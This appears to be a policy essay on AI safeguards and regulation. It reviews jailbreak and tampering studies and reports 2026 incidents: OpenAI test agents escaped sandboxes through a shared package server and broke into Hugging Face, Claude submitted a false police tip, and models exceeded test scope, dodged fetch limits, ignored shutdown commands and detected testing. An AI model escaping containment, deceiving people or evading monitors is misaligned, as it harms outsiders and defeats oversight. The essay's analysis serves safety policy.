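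The final system would have refused about 1 in 2,000 real requests during a month-long trial on Anthropic's traffic. Some of those requests were presumably dangerous, so the rate for harmless ones should be lower. But the mistaken refusals probably aren't spread evenly across users. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If biologists sent 1 request in 200 and received all the refusals, a tenth of their requests would be refused.

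The team also checked whether different safeguards make the same mistakes, because a shared weakness can ruin defence in depth. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges, the scores of the probe and a classifier overlapped less than the scores of two classifiers. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, although the probe needs almost no computation. The team chose the best mixture on the same exchanges it used to measure the result, which slightly inflates the figures, but an equal mixture did almost as well. Adding a safeguard that works differently can therefore help more than adding another of the same kind, even if the different one uses much less computation.

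### What outside testers found

Anthropic organised all of those tests and set their rules. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 leading systems from various companies since November 2023. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute reported finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of dangerous request, for every system it tested.

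The testers had to work harder to get past the safeguards on some systems. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. That is a large improvement, but it covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. Other recent systems still failed against basic, widely available jailbreaks, and the testers usually found it much easier to get help with harmful requests outside biology.

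More capable models were not much better at resisting attack. Differences in capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. The institute concluded that protection depended mostly on how much effort a company put into building, testing and deploying safeguards.

A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break would not stop a government or a well-funded criminal group. It might stop an amateur, unless an expert publishes the jailbreak, which everyone can then use until the company repairs the system. The institute sees strong safeguards mainly as a way to give society time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widespread.

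Anthropic's newer designs can also be broken. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the small-then-larger system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026, a month after their paper, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

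### Sandboxes and shutdown controls

Bengio and colleagues describe sandboxing as an effective way to limit the harm an agent can do, but they give no failure rate to compare with those for classifiers. Sandboxing also has a different drawback, since a sandboxed agent can't do work that requires it to act on the outside world. The payment agent from the earlier example could be tested in a sandbox but couldn't pay anyone from inside it. The escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026 shows that a sandbox can fail, but it isn't enough to estimate how often sandboxes fail.

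The evidence on shutdown is also indirect. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety tests from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and other Chinese institutions, found that models working as agents tended to pursue their goals and disregard human intervention commands. This is a good reason not to rely on an agent to stop when told to. It is little evidence about whether an external control that cuts off the agent's computers would work, because such a control does not need the agent's cooperation.

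A shutdown control also depends on somebody noticing the problem in time. Bengio and colleagues treat shutdown as one of several actions an operator can take after a monitor finds a risk. They add that people who supervise AI systems tend to trust the systems too much and often cannot keep up with their speed.

### Models that anyone can alter

Most of these protections disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights. Classifiers run alongside the model on the company's computers, so a person who downloads the model can leave them out. Refusal training comes with the download because it is part of the weights, but the user can retrain the weights.

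In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) altered 21 open-weight models in the same nine ways. They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fuller and more convincing answers, and ignored alterations that reduced a model's general ability by more than 10 per cent. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of alteration, including the five with extra defences designed to resist attack. Some of the alterations imitated ordinary customisation by users with no bad intentions, which can also weaken safeguards.

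The models tested were mostly small, with up to 8 billion parameters, but size is unlikely to protect a model whose user can change any part of it. Hossain and colleagues also note that inventors have often reported that their defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining, each a small adjustment to the weights, but outside testers have found that the best defences last only several hundred steps.

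Removing dangerous material before training has worked better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Some were trained only after documents that might teach a model about biological threats had been removed, which made up about 8 per cent of the main training text. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training. The filtered models did as well as the others on tests of unrelated knowledge, and they still lacked most of the dangerous knowledge after 10,000 steps of retraining meant to teach it to them. Defences added after training failed more than ten times sooner.

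This is encouraging, because a user cannot uncover knowledge that a model never had. But the result has several limits:

- **The size of the attack.** The retraining took about 17 hours on two advanced chips. A well-funded attacker could do far more, and could use better material.
- **What the researchers measured.** They tested the models on harmless biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, and the models were much smaller than those at the frontier.
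- **Information from elsewhere.** A filtered model could still use dangerous information that a user gave it. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's handling of such topics helped, but no combination of defences survived retraining and supplied information together. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can already find the information gains less from the model.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Bengio and colleagues report that it is more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow kinds of behaviour. A developer might remove advanced virology from a model and lose few customers, but could hardly strip a coding model of the skills that hackers need.

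Some developers have started to use these methods. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI applied some of them to the open-weight models it released in August 2025, and that in the company's own test, versions it had deliberately retrained for harm did not reach its threshold for high risk. *TamperBench* concentrated on models that refuse harmful requests rather than models that lack harmful knowledge, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the result for filtering.

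### Novices in a real laboratory

All these tests count dangerous answers, but an answer causes harm only if someone acts on it. To make a biological weapon, a person also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. These barriers lie outside the model, and researchers have tested one of them.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. The participants worked without expert guidance on tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

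Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), so the models made no measurable difference to the main result. They did seem to help with parts of the work. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and 69 per cent of its members grew cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

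The models in the trial ran without their safety classifiers, so the results also suggest, roughly, that a jailbreak would not have helped a novice much at the time. In a separate exercise, the UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a similar task compared with non-experts who had only the internet. The models were much better at helping people plan the work than at helping them do it by hand.

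The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. It also did not include trained biologists, who might make better use of a model's advice, but it supplied the laboratory and materials, which made the task easier.

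The trial's most serious limitation is that it ended in August 2025 and mostly used models that were on sale that June. Models have become far more capable since then. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case for frontier models. The trial is good evidence that the need for practical skill protected people in mid-2025, but weak evidence that it still does.

Careful trials of AI are often out of date by the time they are published. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that half of all randomised trials in medicine tested a model that was at least 21 months old. For preprints, which researchers publish before peer review, the typical delay was three months. A regulator who waits for the most rigorous evidence will therefore usually be judging models that developers have already replaced.

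### Comparing one company with another

Car buyers can look up how rival models did in the same crash test, but AI buyers have much less information. Anthropic's figures cover only its own systems. The UK AI Security Institute has its own experts attack systems from several companies, but it published the results without naming the systems and says it does not aim to compare developers. Bengio and colleagues find that companies differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, and that no standardised outside audits exist to check whether companies follow their own safety policies.

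Tong and colleagues name the 22 models they tested. They asked each one the same questions, first directly and then with five kinds of jailbreak. Anthropic's Claude models resisted the jailbreaks best. Some of Meta's Llama models looked safe when asked directly but failed several times as often under attack, and in some cases far more often. The rankings changed so much that a company could look good or bad depending on which test it published. The researchers released their test publicly, so developers can now train their models to pass it.

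These results strengthen the case for standards where a good safeguard exists and some companies don't use it. This seems to be the situation with biological misuse of models that run on a company's own servers. The leading classifiers are cheap to run, though the figures leave out development costs, and companies' safeguards differ largely because some companies put in more effort. A binding minimum could bring the weaker companies closer to the best, as the railroad laws did with air brakes once they worked on freight trains. Open-weight models are closer to freight trains before 1887, when air brakes did not yet work on them. A law requiring these models to keep their safeguards after any alteration would demand something nobody yet knows how to build.

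A standard would also have to allow methods to change. A rule based on Anthropic's earlier classifiers would have required nearly 30 times as much computing as the company's final design, probably for weaker protection. Ziosi and colleagues warn that rapid change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus on which to base such a rule. A regulator could instead require each company to let outside experts attack its system for a set time, publish the result and repeat the test after major updates. The experts would have to keep changing their methods. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, which could make the results falsely reassuring, as Volkswagen's emissions software did.

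Publishing results alone might make companies compete to reduce failures that hurt their own customers, as the insurers' ratings made carmakers compete on automatic braking. It would do less to reduce the risk of biological weapons, because most of the victims would not be customers. This is a reason to require the tests and a minimum result. A government could let companies certify their own compliance, except where discovering a failure after release would be too late, as it might be with an open-weight model.

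## AI incidents and defences outside the laboratory

Self-certification works only if companies notice their own failures and admit to them. The police hear about a car crash whatever the manufacturer does, but when an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer during a test, the clearest record is usually in the lab's own files. Several labs had failures of this kind in 2026. AEI argued that the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois and New York would not have required a report of the best-known one, the attack on Hugging Face. The labs' behaviour is therefore a reasonable test of what companies do when disclosure is voluntary, although reporters and politicians were watching closely by the autumn.

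### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The attack began in a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and agents stuck on these tasks looked for the answers elsewhere. Their sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but all of them could reach Artifactory, an internet-connected server that supplied software packages. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in this server. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and copied some private data. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal's cloud service, though Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

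OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it show that the company had several chances to stop this earlier:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using Artifactory to exchange messages with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June.** A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test. They worked out that agents were leaving each other messages and using the server to probe the network, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
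- **5 July.** The agents' activity had crashed Artifactory. Staff found that someone had gained an administrator's powers over it, took it offline and blocked the known weaknesses. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in.
- **19 and 20 July.** Another alert set off an investigation at OpenAI, which connected its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face. It informed the public on 21 July.

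OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, about eight weeks after the first sign of trouble. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion with its own AI models, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026).

The response to the July outage resembles the failures Leveson describes. Staff knew in June that the agents were exchanging messages, but the leaders who handled the outage did not. They treated the outage as a security flaw in one server, when the larger problem was that the agents kept looking for ways out.

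OpenAI also had safeguards that it had not switched on. It used automated monitors to read the reasoning that models write as they work, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may overstate how well the monitors would have worked, because the company improved them during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for. In a test designed after the incident, the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

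Removing some of these protections made sense, because a test of a model's full abilities has to let the model use those abilities. That doesn't explain the missing monitors, which observe a model without restricting it. OpenAI protected its customers' use of its models better than it protected outsiders from its own experiments. Economic theory predicts this when customers can leave a company but the other people it harms have no such option.

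The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, points out that the whole escalation went through one server that the sandboxes shared and that had more access than it needed. This was a common-cause failure, so adding more sandboxes connected to the same server would not have helped.

In response, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment, built more isolated sandboxes and restricted internet access. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, use tools in training or tests. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also paused part of the training of its next models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold at the end of August. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike, and let the research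 groups METR and Redwood Research investigate and publish their own report.

No regulator ordered these measures, which supports Huang's claim that companies can stop when they have to. But OpenAI stopped only after its agents had broken into another company. In June, when OpenAI appeared to be the only victim, it had let the same test continue. It can also relax the new rules at any time.

### What other labs found when they looked

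Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that OpenAI's announcement had prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three, or about 1 in 47,000, in which Claude had broken into outside systems.

In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates it to January. The company then searched about 481 million records, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious. In all four cases, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the internet. The same outside company had built all four tests.

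A lab with strong reasons to look carefully overlooked a break-in for seven months, and found it because an outside evaluator had asked for records. This supports having the embedded evaluators that Amodei wants, even if all they do is make requests.

In May, Google's Gemini model guessed passwords and got into the websites of three real companies during a test by the security firm Irregular. Google disclosed this only when *The Wall Street Journal* approached it in September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays reporting by The Verge. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, observed that Google was by then one of the few big labs that had not admitted to such a lapse.

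Google said the model had mistaken the sites for part of the exercise and stopped when it identified them as real. It called this "mistaken identity" and said the model had acted appropriately, so the episode was not an example of misalignment. That distinction matters much more to a researcher who wants to know why a model misbehaves than to the owner of a website that the model has broken into. When reporting is voluntary, the company also decides what counts as an incident.

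Government testers had the same trouble. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken actions beyond the scope of its tests in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left the internet connection on, which was its usual practice at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute found no evidence of harm, according to a KRDO news report. About one run in five is so far from 1 in 47,000 that neither figure can serve as a general failure rate, because the model, the task and the internet connection all affect the result. The episode is also a warning to supporters of licensing, because an authority that tests dangerous models will need sandboxes at least as good as the labs'.

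### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

The next failure occurred after Anthropic asked one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen websites. On 18 July, the model opened a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip through a web form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

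Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ) and published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) on 9 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police had not known about the tip until Anthropic contacted them, because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. In a small example of societal resilience, an ordinary spam filter, not designed with AI agents in mind, had stopped the tip before any detective spent time on it.

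The instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not mention forms. A hazard analysis of the test might well have caught this omission, since submitting text is one of the main things an agent can do on a web page.

Anthropic's report describes three other kinds of behaviour. In one case, a model that could not reach a university's scientific tool exploited a flaw to run commands on the university's server. In another, a model used an access code found on a state agency's public page to get data without paying the fee. Models also used link-shortening services to get round limits on what they could fetch. Anthropic judged that this behaviour had "minimal real-world impact" and was much less serious than the earlier break-ins. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies, so the company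 notified each one and briefed the White House.

Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that new blocking software stopped every case in the report when the company tested it on them. This test was necessary but easy, since the engineers already knew the cases. Anthropic also conceded that training models to behave well is not enough on its own, at least in the short term. Cutting the connection is more dependable because it works whatever the model does, but the company then learns less about how its models behave on real websites, where customers will use them.

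### What the public record leaves out

| What happened | Date in 2026 | When the public learned | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Claude sent the police a false tip | 18 July | 9 October | Anthropic and the police |
| Gemini entered three companies' websites | May | September | Google, after a newspaper asked |
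| Claude broke into an outside system (the earliest known case) | January | 9 September | Anthropic |

The public heard within days only when the victim had noticed the attack and announced it. The other delays ranged from twelve weeks to about eight months. Four cases are too few for an average, and the sample is biased because it excludes incidents that labs missed or kept to themselves. A lab that searches hard and publishes everything will look worse than one that doesn't search. Anthropic has more entries in the table than Google, but that may only mean that it searched more records.

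News coverage also tends to miss successes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects an attempt to escape from a test, blocks it and alerts a person. If the classifier works, the attempt is recorded in a log and is unlikely to reach the news. Counting only the failures that do makes engineered safeguards look worse than they are, just as famous air crashes make the FAA look worse than it is.

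Outside reviewers can see evidence that companies withhold from the public. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in October, examined the company's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report made METR think the monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

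Anthropic let METR see those examples and publish its criticism, which the law did not require. But safety that depends on models' limited ability will not last as they improve. METR's reviewers became more worried after seeing the unpublished material, which is also a reason to give less weight to what companies publish about themselves.

### Defending everyone else's computers

If labs can't always contain their models, other people's defences matter more. Kapoor and Narayanan have argued for strengthening those defences instead of restricting AI, and events in the autumn of 2026 tested that approach.

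On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use, released emergency patches for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers had alerted them to the flaws after checking the code with models from OpenAI and Google. News of the flaws leaked before the patches were ready. Many people feared that attackers with AI would work out how to exploit them before website owners could update. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

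SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass attacks by 26 October, although attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable on purpose. The break-ins prove that the flaws were usable, but not how many real sites stayed open to attack, and five days is a short time to judge. Still, this was close to what supporters of resilience hope for. AI helped defenders find a weakness shared by most of the web, and they repaired it without asking anyone's permission.

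Website owners still have to install the repair. The BBC has engineers who can restrict a site at short notice, but a dentist whose website someone else built may not know that it runs on PHP. Releasing the repair can increase the danger to owners who haven't installed it, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that advises on computer security, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency believed that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice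 would have prevented nearly all of them.

This is the best evidence so far for Kapoor and Narayanan, because it comes from an agency that sees many attacks and doesn't sell AI. It also shows a limit of licensing frontier models, since nobody can recall the open models that the attackers were using. Requiring checks on who is buying access might have stopped some of the resale.

But good practice protects only the organisations that follow it, and the rise in attacks suggests that many don't. The advice has hardly changed in years: install updates, require a second proof of identity at login, and keep backups offline. A school that still doesn't follow it is unlikely to start because an agency repeats it. The finding also covers only the attacks that the agency saw, and attacks by the most skilful attackers are the hardest to detect.

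### Who gets the strongest tools

Labs can give defenders a head start by letting them use a strong model before everyone else. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it offered the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. About 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million worth of free use.

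The choice makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible quickly. When Apple fixes an iPhone flaw, everyone who installs the update gets the fix. Such fixes don't cover software that a hospital or a water company commissioned for itself, and these organisations are the least able to check their own code. A lab that chooses its own partners also has a commercial reason to favour large customers.

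Hugging Face's experience shows how easily a capable defender can lose access to AI tools. During the break-in, it had to switch to an open-weight model on its own computers. The Cloud Security Alliance advises other companies to prepare this option in advance, because a commercial model's safeguards may lock out people responding to an attack. It can be hard for a filter to distinguish a defender studying malicious code from an attacker writing it. After the incident, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

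Delangue's company makes its money from open models, and the British findings show that attackers use them too. Verifying defenders individually would be a compromise, but someone would have to do the checking, and a two-person IT department may not have time to apply. Early access also lasts only until a similar model is on general sale, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves estimate that this gap is now a few months at most. That is enough time for Apple to update its phones, but a county would need longer to replace its hospitals' computers.

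### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who wanted to build a virus from its genetic sequence would probably buy the DNA from a company that makes it to order. These companies can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks happen outside the AI model, so jailbreaking the model does not disable them.

Many of the largest suppliers screen voluntarily. They formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, which has estimated that its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's capacity. The benefit of seat belts is very roughly proportional to the share of drivers who wear them, but screening 80 per cent of capacity may bring almost no benefit. A careful attacker can buy from suppliers that don't screen, so screening would stop only people who did not know which suppliers to avoid.

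Suppliers that screen orders also miss dangerous ones. In a test reported in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the DNA. Wittmann and colleagues, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), used AI to redesign toxic proteins on a computer and found that screening software missed many of the new designs. The researchers told the software's makers before publishing, and after an update the software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work.

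The second study is a good example of voluntary repair, like the PHP patches. But the update helps only if suppliers use the software, and governments have been slow to require them to. A 2024 American framework directed researchers with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screen, but it did not cover people spending private money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Britain's guidance, issued in October 2024, is voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025.

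The suppliers' incentives explain why voluntary screening falls short of full coverage. A supplier that screens must pay experts to review suspicious orders and loses impatient customers to rivals that don't screen. If a dangerous order were filled, most victims would be outsiders whom no supplier could compensate, as in an AI catastrophe.

Screening DNA orders, one of the most promising forms of societal resilience, therefore needs a binding rule, though not a licence for AI models. A government could require every supplier to screen orders, and could check compliance by sending test orders, as the MIT researchers did. The rule would also need to cover imports and the desktop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA. Nobody would know how many attacks the rule had prevented, because most people whose orders are refused are scientists with incomplete paperwork, and the rest have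 no reason to say what they intended.

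## What rules cost small builders and large ones

A small DNA supplier needs much the same screening software and expertise as a large one, so a law requiring screening would cost it more per order. Opponents of AI rules argue that rules would likewise cost small developers proportionally more, and often add that the largest labs want rules for this reason. Economists can measure what a rule costs different firms. The claim about the labs' motive could be false even if the claim about costs is true, because a rule might ruin small firms even though every large firm had opposed it.

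### Fixed costs and exemptions

Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer, regardless of size, $2 million a year (an invented figure) for staff, outside tests and lawyers.

| Yearly revenue | Cost of the law as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% |
| $100 million | 2% |
| $500 million | 0.4% |
| $50 billion | 0.004% |

As a share of revenue, the cost to the smallest firm is 5,000 times the cost to the largest, and would probably put the smallest firm out of business. If the law exempts firms with revenue under $500 million, no firm's cost exceeds 0.4 per cent of its revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act uses the same $500 million threshold, and some American state laws have similar ones.

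Some costs rise with size. A company with more users has more suspicious conversations to review, for example. Licensing also adds the cost of waiting, which the table leaves out. A start-up that spends $5 million a month and has one product would spend $30 million during a six-month wait for approval, while a large lab could keep selling its existing models.

A rule that exempts firms with low revenue can also miss the firms that matter. Safe Superintelligence, a lab founded in 2024, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling anything. A threshold based on training cost would cover such a lab and still spare nearly every small business. But it would miss a small firm that strips the safeguards from an open-weight model.

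### Apps and Europe's data-protection law

The most detailed statistics on how a technology law affects small firms concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began to enforce on 25 May 2018. Firms that handle the personal data of people in the EU need a legal basis for doing so, such as consent, and must let people see, correct and erase their data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. Most of these duties apply to firms of any size.

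Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number available fell from 2.8 million at the end of 2017 to about 1.9 million a year later. They concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of existing apps and cut new app releases by 47.2 per cent.

Few people used the apps that left. The missing new apps mattered more, because developers can't easily predict which ones will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total. The researchers used a model of how people choose apps to estimate that the law would eventually reduce the app market's value to consumers by 32 per cent.

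A response from the University of Oxford (2022) suggests that Google's removal of outdated apps may explain the departures instead. Google announced the plan in December 2017 and began its first big clear-out the next year. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and the number in its store hardly changed that spring. If the law had made a third of all apps unprofitable, Apple's store should have shrunk too.

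Google's clear-out is a strong objection to the figure for departures, but a weaker one to the figure for new apps. Janßen and colleagues also had data from Apple's store, where new arrivals fell by about half as well, and Google's clear-out can't explain that. Arrivals had started to fall on both platforms in 2017. The researchers think developers were anticipating the law, but the market may also have been filling up. Since the law covered apps from every country, there are no unaffected apps to compare against.

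They also surveyed 650 German developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed. These figures suggest a real effect, but a smaller one than the store data do. The survey left out developers who had quit, and developers may blame a law for a product that was failing anyway.

### Investment in new companies

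Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect. Their difference-in-differences method uses the change in America to estimate what would have happened in Europe without the law. For example, if each had 100 deals a month beforehand and America then rose to 110, Europe should have reached 110 too without the law. If Europe had only 81, the estimated effect would be a fall of about 26 per cent.

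INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) describes a study that used data from January 2014 to April 2019. It estimated that monthly investment deals in the EU fell by 26.1 per cent relative to the United States after GDPR. The fall was 30.3 per cent for companies up to three years old and about 31 per cent for companies that relied more on data.

The youngest companies suffered only slightly more than average, so this study is better evidence that the law discouraged investment in technology companies generally than that it disproportionately affected the newest ones.

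The method fails if something else hurt European start-ups, or helped American ones, in the same months. A later paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), partly deals with this by also comparing industries. In the European industries most exposed to the law, deals that involved American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2 per cent relative to less exposed industries and to the United States. A general slump in Europe should have affected both kinds of industry, so the law is a more likely cause. Investors who avoid European start-ups may still fund similar companies elsewhere, so the loss to Europe may be larger than the loss to the world.

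### Why websites kept the largest suppliers

Websites use outside vendors to sell their advertising space, count their visitors and host their videos. For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018 while appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site used. One week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, the sites' links to vendors had fallen by 15 per cent. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase.

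By the end of the year, both the number of links and the overall concentration had returned to their earlier levels. But advertising, which was 25.3 per cent more concentrated after a week, was still 6.3 per cent more concentrated in December.

Websites' use of vendors had been growing for years, so that growth may explain the recovery and hide a lasting effect of the law. Websites may also have added vendors again once they noticed that nobody was punishing them, since regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. With stricter enforcement, the law's effects on competition and privacy might have lasted longer.

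*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of research on the law, cites the 17 per cent rise as a sign that small and medium-sized firms are increasingly disadvantaged. That overstates the evidence, because in most of this market the rise lasted only months.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred the big vendors because they offered better products or seemed less of a legal risk. If legal risk was the reason, the small vendors lost business because customers were nervous, whatever the vendors' own compliance costs were. Exempting small vendors from the rules would then not have helped them, and might have made customers more nervous. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers could behave the same way.

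### What the privacy studies leave out

These studies measure apps, investments and market shares, but not the value of the privacy people gained. Janßen and colleagues say their estimate covers only the costs, for policymakers to weigh against other aims. Apps became less intrusive after the law, though that trend had already begun. Some of the missing apps may have been able to make money only by selling their users' data, in which case losing them was part of the law's purpose.

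Unlike a safety rule for frontier models, the GDPR restricts the use of data that many internet companies depend on for income, so it reduces their revenue as well as raising their costs. A requirement to test a model for weapons knowledge adds a cost but leaves the developer free to sell the product, and it would apply to far fewer firms. The privacy results are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect, but they do show that a law can keep firms from being started, and legislators don't hear from those would-be founders when they consult the industry.

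Boomhower's study of Texas oil and gas producers is a closer comparison because it examined harm as well as cost. The rule it studied reduced pollution, possibly in part because the smallest producers closed.

### French firms that stop at 49 employees

Exemptions also give a firm near the threshold a reason to stay under it. In the earlier example, a company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million has to spend all of the additional $2 million on compliance.

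In France, a company with 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties, and many more firms have 49 employees than 50. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, compared the actual distribution of firm sizes with the smooth curve they would expect without the rules. In a later revision, they used the bulge below 50 and the shortage above it to estimate that the rules cost as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. Workers lost the most and large firms lost a little. Small firms gained, because they escaped the rules and could hire at lower wages.

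Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied patents in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*. Firms usually innovated more when demand rose in their export markets, but those with just under 50 employees responded much less. The researchers estimated that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 per cent, which would lower yearly growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. The loss was confined to minor improvements, because a firm with a major invention expects to grow far past 50 employees and so isn't deterred by the threshold.

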